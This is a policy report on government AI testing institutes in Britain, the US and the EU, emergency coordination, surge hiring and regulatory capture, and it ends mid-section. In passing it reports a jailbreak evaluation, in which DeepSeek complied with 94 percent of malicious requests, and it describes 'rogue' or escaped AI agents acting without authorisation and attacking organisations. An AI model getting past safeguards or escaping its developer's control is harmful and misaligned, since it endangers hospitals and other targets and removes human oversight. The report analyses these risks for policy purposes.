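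Kyle changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. In a statement to Parliament, repeated in the House of Lords and published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he linked its work to national security and protecting citizens from crime. He also said the economic growth the government wanted depended on reducing the risks of AI. The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. The narrower remit lets about a hundred specialists study hacking and weapons in more depth, but it leaves discrimination by AI systems to regulators who may not have anyone able to test a frontier model.

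The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, some of whom had worked at frontier developers. It also had priority access to public computing facilities worth about £1.5 billion, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, so its researchers could run large experiments without asking a company for chips.

By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models. On hacking tasks suited to an apprentice, models succeeded about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete some tasks that normally need an expert with ten years' experience. Results like these are useful to a government because they show a trend across companies. A developer can run the same tests on its own models, but seldom on a competitor's before release.

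The institute has no right to demand access to models. The Straits Times notes that the institute tests the most powerful models before release because the developers agree to it. In return, developers get free advice from specialists and can say that a government has examined their product. The institute does not certify models as safe and can't stop a launch.

The institute's budget was falling until October 2026. DSIT gave it £66 million in 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year after that, until 2029–30, a cut of 9 percent before inflation. DSIT described the lower amount as enough "to maintain current operations", although the number of models to test was growing. It also reserved the right to move money between years and away from programmes that performed poorly, so the £60 million was not guaranteed.

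The £120 million that the government added in October reversed the cut. HM Treasury says the money is for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards, but does not say how many years it covers. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade association techUK, which had asked for more money for the institute, gives no period either. If the government spreads the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year. If it spreads it over four years, starting with the current one, the institute will have £90 million a year. Either would be an increase of at least half, but the institute can offer permanent jobs only if it knows the money will continue.

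### The American centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit. It put the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release.

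Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It kept testing models and published a detailed comparison of Chinese and American ones that September. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The finding suited the administration's policy towards China, but the centre published its methods, so critics could examine them.

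In April 2026, the government appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the institute's director and asked him to resign within days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites the Washington Post, the White House acted when it realised that he had worked for Anthropic, because the administration was then in a dispute with the company. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over a week later and left after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. In November he was still doing both jobs.

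Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer. If a government rejects candidates because it is quarrelling with their former employer, it loses some of the best ones and warns others that the job is insecure. Rejecting only those with a real conflict of interest, such as shares in the company, would exclude far fewer people.

In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of them. The pause was meant to last while the government carried out the new executive order on advanced AI. The centre could still test models and share the results within government. A month earlier, White House officials had made it withdraw an announcement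 that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

Officials disagreed about the reasons. Cairncross and his allies wanted security to count for more in judging models, and the rise of models that can carry out cyberattacks gave them a serious argument. Others in the administration thought the executive order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. David Sacks, a White House adviser, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow model releases. OpenAI sided with the centre and asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities.

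A short halt while officials agreed on rules for secret material would have been reasonable, but the centre still hadn't resumed publishing in November, five months later. Members of Congress had asked for an explanation in August, and the summer's break-ins had given the public more reason to want an independent account of what the models could do.

The White House was also taking over some of the centre's management. Around April, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. That would mean Cairncross was already helping to manage the centre when he told it to stop publishing. The administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the two men. It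 is unclear how this plan relates to the informal reporting that the Associated Press described in November. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, but both describe authority moving to the White House.

The centre is very small. At the cost per person in the Institute for Progress plan, its current $10 million pays for about 22 people, while $20 million would pay for 44 and $100 million for about 219. All three sums have come up in Congress this year, causing some confusion about how much the centre will get.

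The $100 million comes from a discussion draft that representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on 4 June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would authorise this amount for each year from 2027 to 2029 and give the centre its first basis in law. The two representatives then split the draft into separate bills. Three weeks later, the House science committee unanimously approved the bill for the centre, which authorises only $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

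By mid-September none of these bills had reached the House floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte told a conference Congress might combine the bills and vote in December. A Senate bill from February would put the centre into law and make it easier for the government to hire technical experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The House committee's bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

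Even if one of these bills passes, the centre won't automatically receive the money. An authorisation only sets a spending limit, and Congress must provide the money through a separate appropriation. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the group of agencies that includes NIST, and lists AI among the research fields to support. The recommendation is not yet law. In the meantime, Congress has passed a stopgap that keeps agencies at their current funding until 11 December, according to Executive Gov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*. Until then, the centre continues to receive funding at a rate of $10 million a year. Raising that to $100 million would add about a tenth of one percent to the Senate committee's total, so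 the obstacle is a lack of agreement on what the centre is for.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies set up their own systems or hire private evaluators. A good answer is that government testers can use secret intelligence, run the same test on every company's models, and examine foreign models whose developers haven't invited outside testing, as the centre did with DeepSeek. But a private evaluator that publishes its results may now inform the public more than a government centre that can't publish its own.

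### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up the AI Office within the Commission in early 2024 to help carry out the AI Act. The act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. These companies must test the models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model could cause such harm if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

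The office can demand documents and, if they are not enough, test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The company must provide access for these tests, including access to the source code if required. The Commission can require the company to reduce a risk or take a model off the European market. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million.

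These powers are much stronger than those of the British or American testers, but the office does not license models, so a company can release one in Europe without waiting for the office to test it. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice must send the office a report on a model's risks by the time they release it. The office's staff may therefore begin by reading a company's account of its tests, when the British testers have already run their own. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show in some other way that it follows the law.

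The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but its headcount is not directly comparable to the British institute's because many of its staff write guidance, coordinate with national authorities, or promote research and the use of AI. Only one unit specialises in the safety of general-purpose models. Low pay and the Commission's slow hiring procedure make it difficult to recruit technical staff. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with assessing dangers such as weapons, hacking and loss of control. Contractors can start sooner than new officials, but the office still needs its own staff to judge the quality of their tests.

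It is also unclear how much compute the office can use. The EU co-owns some of Europe's largest supercomputers, but researchers and companies compete for time on them, and the office can't wait its turn when it needs to test a model that is about to be released. If the office lacks the staff or computers to examine a model properly, its legal right to do so is less useful.

A company that might have to pay €900 million will probably have its lawyers check every answer it gives. The office may therefore learn less from informal conversations than the British institute does. But it has an advantage with developers that won't cooperate, because it can require them to answer. A panel of independent scientists can also formally warn the office about a model, so it doesn't have to rely on companies to report problems.

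### Other countries and the international network

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 within a public agency for information technology. It connects many ministries and publishes guides to testing, but it has no power to punish companies. Singapore gave the job to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which works closely with academics and does much of its work on how models behave in Asian languages. Canada announced its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, less per year than the British institute spends in two months. It relies partly on grants to outside researchers. India's institute, announced in January 2025, links universities and other partners, and focuses more on Indian languages and social conditions than on catastrophic misuse. China's equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a group of existing universities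 and research institutes that represents the country abroad. It gives the other institutes contact with Chinese scientists they need to reach, but it isn't a single government laboratory with its own testing programme. Chinese regulators require companies to have some public AI services assessed before launch, mainly for unlawful or politically sensitive content.

Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Canada, launched an international network of institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China and India did not take part. The members have tested the same models together, and quickly found that small differences in translation or scoring changed the results. In one exercise they compared safeguards in ten languages and found them somewhat weaker outside English. An institute that tests only in English can therefore miss a danger to most of the world,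 which is a practical reason to cooperate.

The network has no power over companies or its own members. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Shared methods would let a small country rely on a larger one's tests instead of repeating them, but only if the larger country shares its results. An American centre that can't publish has much less to offer the others.

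### How far the design explains the output

The three main bodies differ on almost every choice.

| Choice | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision | Executive decision; bills pending | EU law and a Commission decision |
| Place in government | Technology ministry | Commerce Department, with growing White House control | European Commission |
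| Mandate | Research and testing, mainly for security | Testing and voluntary standards | Enforcement, testing and promotion of AI |
| Money | £60 million a year planned, plus £120 million over an unstated period | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Senior technical pay | $126,000–175,000 | Federal scales, usually below $200,000 | $52,000–109,000 |
| Compute | Priority access to public supercomputers | Shared government testbeds proposed in the House draft | Unclear |
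| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | No general right to test first; can demand access for an evaluation |
| Publication | Regular reports | Halted since June 2026 | Mostly rules and guidance |

The clearest case of cause and effect is in the United States, where the centre stopped publishing because officials told it to. It had the same $10 million before and after June, and it continued to test models. More money would not have prevented the halt, but a law requiring the centre to publish might have.

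Britain's institute had more money, better pay than most of the civil service, good access to compute, an early start and support from ministers of both main parties. All of these arrived within about two years, so nobody can say how much each contributed to its larger output. Its record is evidence that voluntary access can produce a lot of useful testing while companies want to cooperate, but not of what would happen if a developer refused.

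The EU may have produced few model tests because of low pay, uncertain compute, a wide mandate or fining powers that are only months old, so it is too early to blame its decision to combine testing with enforcement. Published reports are also an imperfect measure of all three bodies' work, because a tester may persuade a company to fix a dangerous flaw before launch without publishing anything.

Some of these explanations may soon be easier to tell apart. Britain is adding money without new legal powers, so a sharp rise in the number or depth of its tests would suggest that a lack of money had been holding them back. The EU now has its full powers but still pays its specialists poorly. If it struggles to examine a model after forcing a company to hand it over, it will need to raise salaries more than it needs to pass another law.

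## Coordinating the rest of government and preparing for emergencies

A testing institute can warn ministers that a model is good at finding flaws in software, but it can't repair the software or order a hospital to disconnect its computers. In the October 2026 emergency over flaws in the programming language PHP, governments mostly needed repairs and quick decisions. In Britain, 32 government services went offline while staff hurried to fix the flaws, according to Paul in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*. Experts from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority on cyber security, worked with OpenAI, whose technology had found the flaws.

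Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, thinks it "likely, if not inevitable" that AI agents will breach the country's cyber defences, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. The government believes such incidents could move faster and spread more widely than its emergency arrangements can handle, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*.

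### Who takes charge

If someone uses an AI model to attack hospitals, the health ministry knows which machines keep patients alive, the intelligence services may know who the attacker is, and the technology ministry knows whom to call at the company that built the model. To coordinate them, a government can put one ministry in charge, build a permanent agency, or set up a task force close to its leader.

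| | Central task force | Lead ministry | Permanent agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Starts within days and can get quick decisions from the leader | Starts quickly, but slows down when another ministry objects | Takes years to build, but responds fastest once it has practised |
| Expertise | Borrowed from other bodies | Good in its own field, thin elsewhere | Deepest, if staff keep up with the technology |
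| Accountability | Mainly to the leader | A minister answers to the legislature | Depends on the law that governs it |
| Example | US Super Intelligence Force | Britain's Government Cyber Unit | Britain's NCSC |

The Government Cyber Unit is part of DSIT. According to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament, it has a budget of more than £210 million and is responsible for holding other departments to account for their cyber risks and coordinating the response to fast-moving incidents. A minister usually can't give orders to a colleague of equal rank, so a unit like this needs the prime minister's support when a department refuses to cooperate.

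The NCSC, part of the British electronic intelligence service GCHQ, handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, twice as many as the year before, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. So its staff already know whom to contact during a serious incident, but they specialise in computers and would not be the right people to run the response to an engineered biological virus.

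The best arrangement is probably a permanent agency for each main type of emergency, with a small team near the head of government to settle disputes between ministries. A task force can fill in while a government builds the agencies, but it is a poor substitute because its members have other jobs and the next leader may not want it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a US task force called the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton in charge alongside three other leaders. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'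 led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part.

Clayton was a corporate lawyer for more than two decades before he led the agency that regulates American financial markets. He later worked as a federal prosecutor and became director of national intelligence in August. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he is neither an AI researcher nor a technology executive, though he helped set up his law firm's cyber security practice. His limited technical background matters less than it might seem, because a coordinator mainly has to find the right experts and get agencies to act. The bigger weakness is that none of the named leaders comes from the Department of Homeland Security, which helps protect power grids and water systems, from the health department, or from the Commerce Department, which houses the American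 testing centre.

The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do about them. The report is due on about 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, adds that the Force will review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, then recommend better ways to respond under existing powers. The review is useful because an agency can't respond to a break-in that nobody has reported. But if it finds that no law requires a company to report an escaped agent, the Force can only recommend such a law. The published accounts mention no budget for the Force and no power over companies.

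Trump also wants the Force to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton argues that being first will leave the country better able to manage the risks, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). His argument has some merit, because a country that is ahead discovers a dangerous capability first and has some time to prepare before its adversaries have it too.

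The two aims conflict when a company finds a serious fault and needs two months to fix it. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that Trump ranks staying ahead of China and keeping AI's economic gains above the public's concerns. The United States has combined such aims before, in the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to different agencies. One test of the February report will be whether it describes any danger for which the government would accept a delay.

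There appears to be no public news of the Force's work from the two months after its launch, which is not surprising halfway through a 120-day task. Other parts of the government have acted without waiting for the Force. The Justice Department started its own task force in November, and staff of the testing centre began reporting informally to the White House. Clayton may therefore have to coordinate arrangements that other officials have already made.

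### An accord without a monitor

Five days before announcing the Force, Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump told reporters he was already seeing "tremendous self-policing".

No published account explains how the government would know whether a company was keeping its promises. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Clayton might be that person, but Trump mentioned the accord only as background when he announced the Force, and the Force's public charter tasks don't include checking compliance with it. A company's auditor could find a serious failure and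 tell only the company's board.

A voluntary promise can still be useful if people can see when a company breaks it. The government could ask each company to publish the name of its auditor, the date of each audit and the number of faults still open after 90 days. This would not need a new law, and the Force could collect the answers for its report.

### What the new Congress plans

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, about a month before the Force's report is due. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats' oversight plans include examining how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

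Congress also has a problem coordinating its work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take over some of their work. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but on 1 December he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said what he thinks of the idea.

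Republicans and Democrats in the House have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, they plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence community to work out the cause and advise Congress. They could start quickly, but a caucus is an informal group and, unlike a committee with subpoena power, can't force a company to hand over its records.

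Representative Lori Trahan is also rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would require more reporting of safety incidents and add audits of automated AI research. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Trump could veto the bill if it passed, so the Democrats' most dependable tool in 2027 will be public hearings, where they can question Clayton about his report.

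### Britain's defences in cyber and biology

The British government is spending more on defences than on testing models. The first four items in this table come from HM Treasury and add up to £295 million, compared with the extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The last item comes from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Use AI to detect and track biological threats |
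| Biological surveillance and countermeasures | £65 million | Watch for dangerous germs and develop medicines against the most important ones |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Use AI agents in cyber defence, with £25 million of the money going to a challenge fund for British innovators |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70 million | Use AI to find weak points in infrastructure and across the economy |
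| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents |

techUK describes the money for AI security and cyber defence as new, in contrast to the Budget's money for quantum technology, which it says the government repackaged. How long the money has to last is less clear. The Treasury spreads its £23 million for research on AI and the economy over three years, but gives no period for any of the defensive programmes. The NERV Centre could have £70 million for one year or £17.5 million a year for four, and those would be very different organisations. The Budget also promised £154 million to strengthen cyber defences. It is unclear whether that includes the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre.

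Dan Jarvis, the security minister, set out the Cyber Shield in a speech after Anthropic delayed the release of Claude Mythos. He wants AI to find and repair flaws at machine speed. In the NCSC's version, "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend against attacks as they happen. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the plan but warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that the wrong defensive action in a hospital can do as much damage as the attack. For example, an agent trying to disconnect a suspicious computer might disconnect a patient monitor. It would be safer to let agents act alone only where staff can reverse the action within minutes.

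The NERV Centre will help only if someone repairs the flaws it finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports the government's claim that its existing monitoring service has helped cut the time to fix a known flaw from 50 days to 8. If a department learned of 10 flaws a day, this would reduce the number waiting for repair from 500 to 80. But if AI then found 60 a day and each still took 8 days to fix, 480 would be waiting, almost as many as at the start. Some of the £70 million should therefore pay for engineers who make repairs. Two pilot schemes have already found and fixed more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, so officials know that finding and fixing can be done together.

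The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit. Its first tasks are to detect new threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*. OpenAI and Anthropic will give it credits to use their models. Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak 12 days sooner means starting the response with one-sixteenth as many cases.

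The lab can't manufacture vaccines or treat patients, so its value depends on other programmes. In the past year, Moderna opened a vaccine factory at Harwell and the UK government promised money for a Network of National Biosecurity Centres, according to its *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*. If AI designs a vaccine in a week but manufacturing and safety trials still take months, most of the delay remains.

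The News International's *World's first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics* reports that Ben Spencer, the opposition's AI spokesman, called the package a "shopping list of projects" without a strategy. That is unfair to the individual projects, most of which would be useful whatever happens with AI, but it is a better criticism of how they fit together. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes the government's strategy as forming institutions outside existing departments, and each new institution is one more body to coordinate.

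Narayan, Jarvis and the cyber minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport jointly lead the work on protecting government systems with AI. Jarvis also leads a wider programme against cyberattacks, while the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the culture department are working out how to contain an escaped agent. Ministers could simplify this by putting the new agentic security unit in charge of any such incident for the first 48 hours, to avoid early disputes over who is responsible.

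### Bringing in experts during a crisis

Surge capacity means powers and expert staff that a government arranges in advance so it can use them quickly in an emergency. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI argues that the United States has too little of it. Most of the experts work outside government, and agencies can't afford to hire hundreds of them permanently. Their knowledge would also go out of date once they left the companies building new models. The government can't know in advance whether it will need specialists in cyberattacks, biology or model behaviour.

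Three existing routes for bringing in outside experts look the most promising, but each usually takes three to six months. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow someone and share the cost with the person's employer, but the act excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. An agency can appoint company staff as experts or consultants, but they may not do work that its regular employees already do. "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work, but the agency cannot share the cost.

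Security clearances take longer still. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and getting access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and can't get the necessary clearance. The Institute for Law & AI adds that rules on past drug use could exclude or discourage others, especially in Silicon Valley.

Pay and conflicts of interest are harder obstacles to remove because solving one tends to worsen the other. If an AI company kept paying its engineer during six weeks of government service, the engineer would lose no income but would be investigating the industry that pays them. An engineer with $2 million in company shares could sell them first, but few people would do that for a six-week job. Restrictions on later work could also last much longer than the job. Abolishing conflict-of-interest rules would be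 a mistake, since nobody should help decide whether to shut down a model made by a company they partly own. A narrower solution is to let shareholders work on technical questions, such as how an agent spreads, and leave every decision about a company to officials without shares in the industry.

The most complete proposal in *Building AI Surge Capacity* is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear members in advance, train them together, and give them pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Agencies could also pay contractors a retainer to be available at short notice, use temporary clearances, and list the experts they already employ. Congress or the Office of Personnel Management could create a special hiring route for emergencies. Kupor, who runs that office and is a member of the Super Intelligence Force, could start on this without waiting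 for Congress.

A company whose own systems are under attack will want to keep its best people, so the expert reserve could recruit more people than it expects to need and draw many of them from universities. Experts who have never worked in government may also be slow to learn how it makes decisions, and regular exercises would help with this.

### One emergency, with and without preparation

Suppose criminals steal a frontier model and use it to run agents that lock hospital computers and demand a ransom. The agents hit 20 new organisations every day. A team with access to secret evidence about the thieves could find a way to block the agents in five days, while a team without it would need ten. Everything in this example is invented except the normal hiring time of three to six months.

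| Day | No advance arrangements | A reserve and a single emergency desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hospitals report to different agencies, and nobody connects the attacks | The desk connects the reports and calls 40 reservists |
| 3 | Officials telephone universities and companies to ask for names | The 25 reservists who could come start work, already cleared |
| 8 | Company lawyers are still discussing shares and liability | The team blocks the agents after 160 organisations have suffered attacks |
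| 20 | Volunteers and contractors start, without the secret evidence | The reservists have gone home, and the hospitals continue repairs |
| 30 | The volunteers block the agents after 600 organisations have suffered attacks | Officials publish a first account of what went wrong |
| 90–180 | The first people hired through normal routes arrive | The reserve practises with the lessons of the attack |

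The prepared government finishes 22 days sooner, 17 because its experts start earlier and five because they can read the secret evidence. This spares 440 organisations from attack, which saves $440 million if each attack costs $1 million. Paying 200 reservists $20,000 a year each for training and availability would cost $4 million a year, so the reserve would pay for itself even if it were needed only once in 110 years. Clearances and exercises would add to the cost, but probably not enough to change the result.

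The saving is so large partly because the attack lasts for weeks. If it had ended by itself after two days, the reserve would have arrived too late to prevent anything. Only better-protected hospitals or a developer that kept its model from being stolen would then have helped.

### Paying for defences or controlling developers

As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, general defences work whichever model an attacker uses. The flaws in PHP existed before any AI model found them. Strict rules for one developer might have delayed their discovery, but criminals or a foreign government could then have found them first. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* quotes Sam Altman as saying that no company can deal with dangers such as new biological threats alone and that society as a whole has to respond. He is right, although this position is also convenient for a developer, since taxpayers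 would pay for much of the response.

A smaller country can also control its own general defences. The British government, for example, can repair British hospital software without anyone's permission. It has less control over American models. In September 2026, Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with British testers until American testers had finished. Britain has since regained access but could lose it again. A British law can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but rules on how an American company trains one in California are much harder to enforce.

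The case for controlling developers is that they can often prevent harm more cheaply at its source. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar. If each of 100 organisations spent $200,000 checking its systems, the total would be $20 million for failures that one company could have prevented. Calling the agents "rogue" can hide the developer's responsibility, and Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable describes the word as "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". Defences are also weakest against the worst biological attacks, because surveillance detects a germ only after someone has released it.

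These two approaches compete less for money than they seem to. Hospitals need public funds to replace old computers, but a rule that developers must contain their agents costs the government little beyond inspectors. The rule is politically harder because it needs a law and the companies may oppose it. A government can therefore announce hundreds of millions for defences and look active without changing developers' duties.

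Britain risks doing this. Narayan has promised to legislate "wherever necessary", and the government is considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers in his October plans, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that even the duty to report incidents was only under consideration and might apply only to operators of essential services.

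The best first step would be to require developers to report escaped agents, because this would also help defenders. If a developer had to report an escape within 24 hours, the NCSC could warn other possible targets while the agent was still active. A duty that covered only hospitals would miss the most useful information, because a hospital may never learn which model attacked it, while the developer has records of what its agents did.

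## Keeping a public unit independent of companies and politics

A duty to report escaped AI agents works only if officials enforce it. Those officials may rely on the developers they oversee for access to models, technical explanations and perhaps their next job. They also work for ministers who want AI companies to invest. These ties create a risk of regulatory capture, but they don't prove that it has happened, and critics often use the term when a regulator merely agrees with a company.

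### Telling capture from ordinary influence

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its classic form in 1971, although his article never used that phrase. A government can hand out money, fix prices and keep competitors out of a market, so an industry may seek regulation. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, credit him with undermining the belief that governments regulate only to correct market failures. An anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. That seems fair, since governments also impose rules that industries fight for years, such as limits on cigarette advertising.

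Carpenter and Moss (2013) set a stricter standard. Someone who alleges capture has to state what the public interest required, show that the policy departed from it, and show that the industry caused the departure. Causation is usually the hardest to show, because a regulator may do what a company wants for other reasons, such as the company being right or voters wanting the same thing.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this test exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case meets it without controversy. They say the closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s, which controlled American air fares and routes. Engstrom (2013) objects that people can present almost any policy as serving the public interest. A public body is therefore easier to judge against a narrow duty, such as publishing its test results, than against the public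 interest.

The test for capture can be applied to the halt in the American testing centre's publications. The halt goes against the public's interest in knowing what the centre finds. But officials ordered it, and OpenAI had sided with the centre, so the publicly available evidence doesn't show capture by industry. Capture by those in power is more plausible, though the officials' security concerns may have been genuine.

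Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, which makes regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it do more harm than good. If an institute softens one finding in twenty to keep a company friendly, the other nineteen are still worth having. But if it declares a dangerous model safe and hospitals install the model as a result, the public would have been better off without the institute. Strong capture is probably much rarer, and ProMarket argues that capture alone seldom justifies abolishing an agency.

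### How companies influence AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts how companies were trying to influence American AI rules. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of these in Europe. Each interviewee saw a list of possible routes of influence and said which mattered most.

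| Route | Interviews that named it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would let China win an arms race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and trade associations |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding research or lending compute |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives and engineers |
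| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for articles and events |

The numbers count the interviews in which an expert mentioned a route and don't measure how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and they approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Their most common fear was weak regulation or none at all.

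Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), are much more pessimistic and call capture an emergency. They list 27 mechanisms of capture and identify 249 instances in 100 news articles, but say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. One of their two most common categories covers companies that break or stretch laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. This can be serious wrongdoing, but it is capture only if it also distorts the decisions of the officials responsible. The study is more useful as a list of mechanisms to look for than as evidence of how often they succeed.

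A testing institute also has weaknesses that a legislature doesn't. Because developers give the British institute access voluntarily, its staff have a reason to word a critical report gently. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that if a developer refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Rost rates the institute as "failing" on the power to correct or stop a model, although this is one analyst's rating.

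Expertise creates a similar dependence. A developer knows how it trained a model and which tests went badly, and it can choose what to share. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details because they know far more of the facts. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An institute with its own specialists is in a stronger position, but those specialists may have worked at a frontier developer and learned there which dangers to take seriously.

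Influence is hardest to detect when it comes through shared ways of thinking. Company safety frameworks and government testers both concentrate on weapons and hacking, but that agreement alone doesn't show whether the testers copied the companies' priorities or both groups reached the same conclusion from the same evidence.

### Lobbying and movement between jobs

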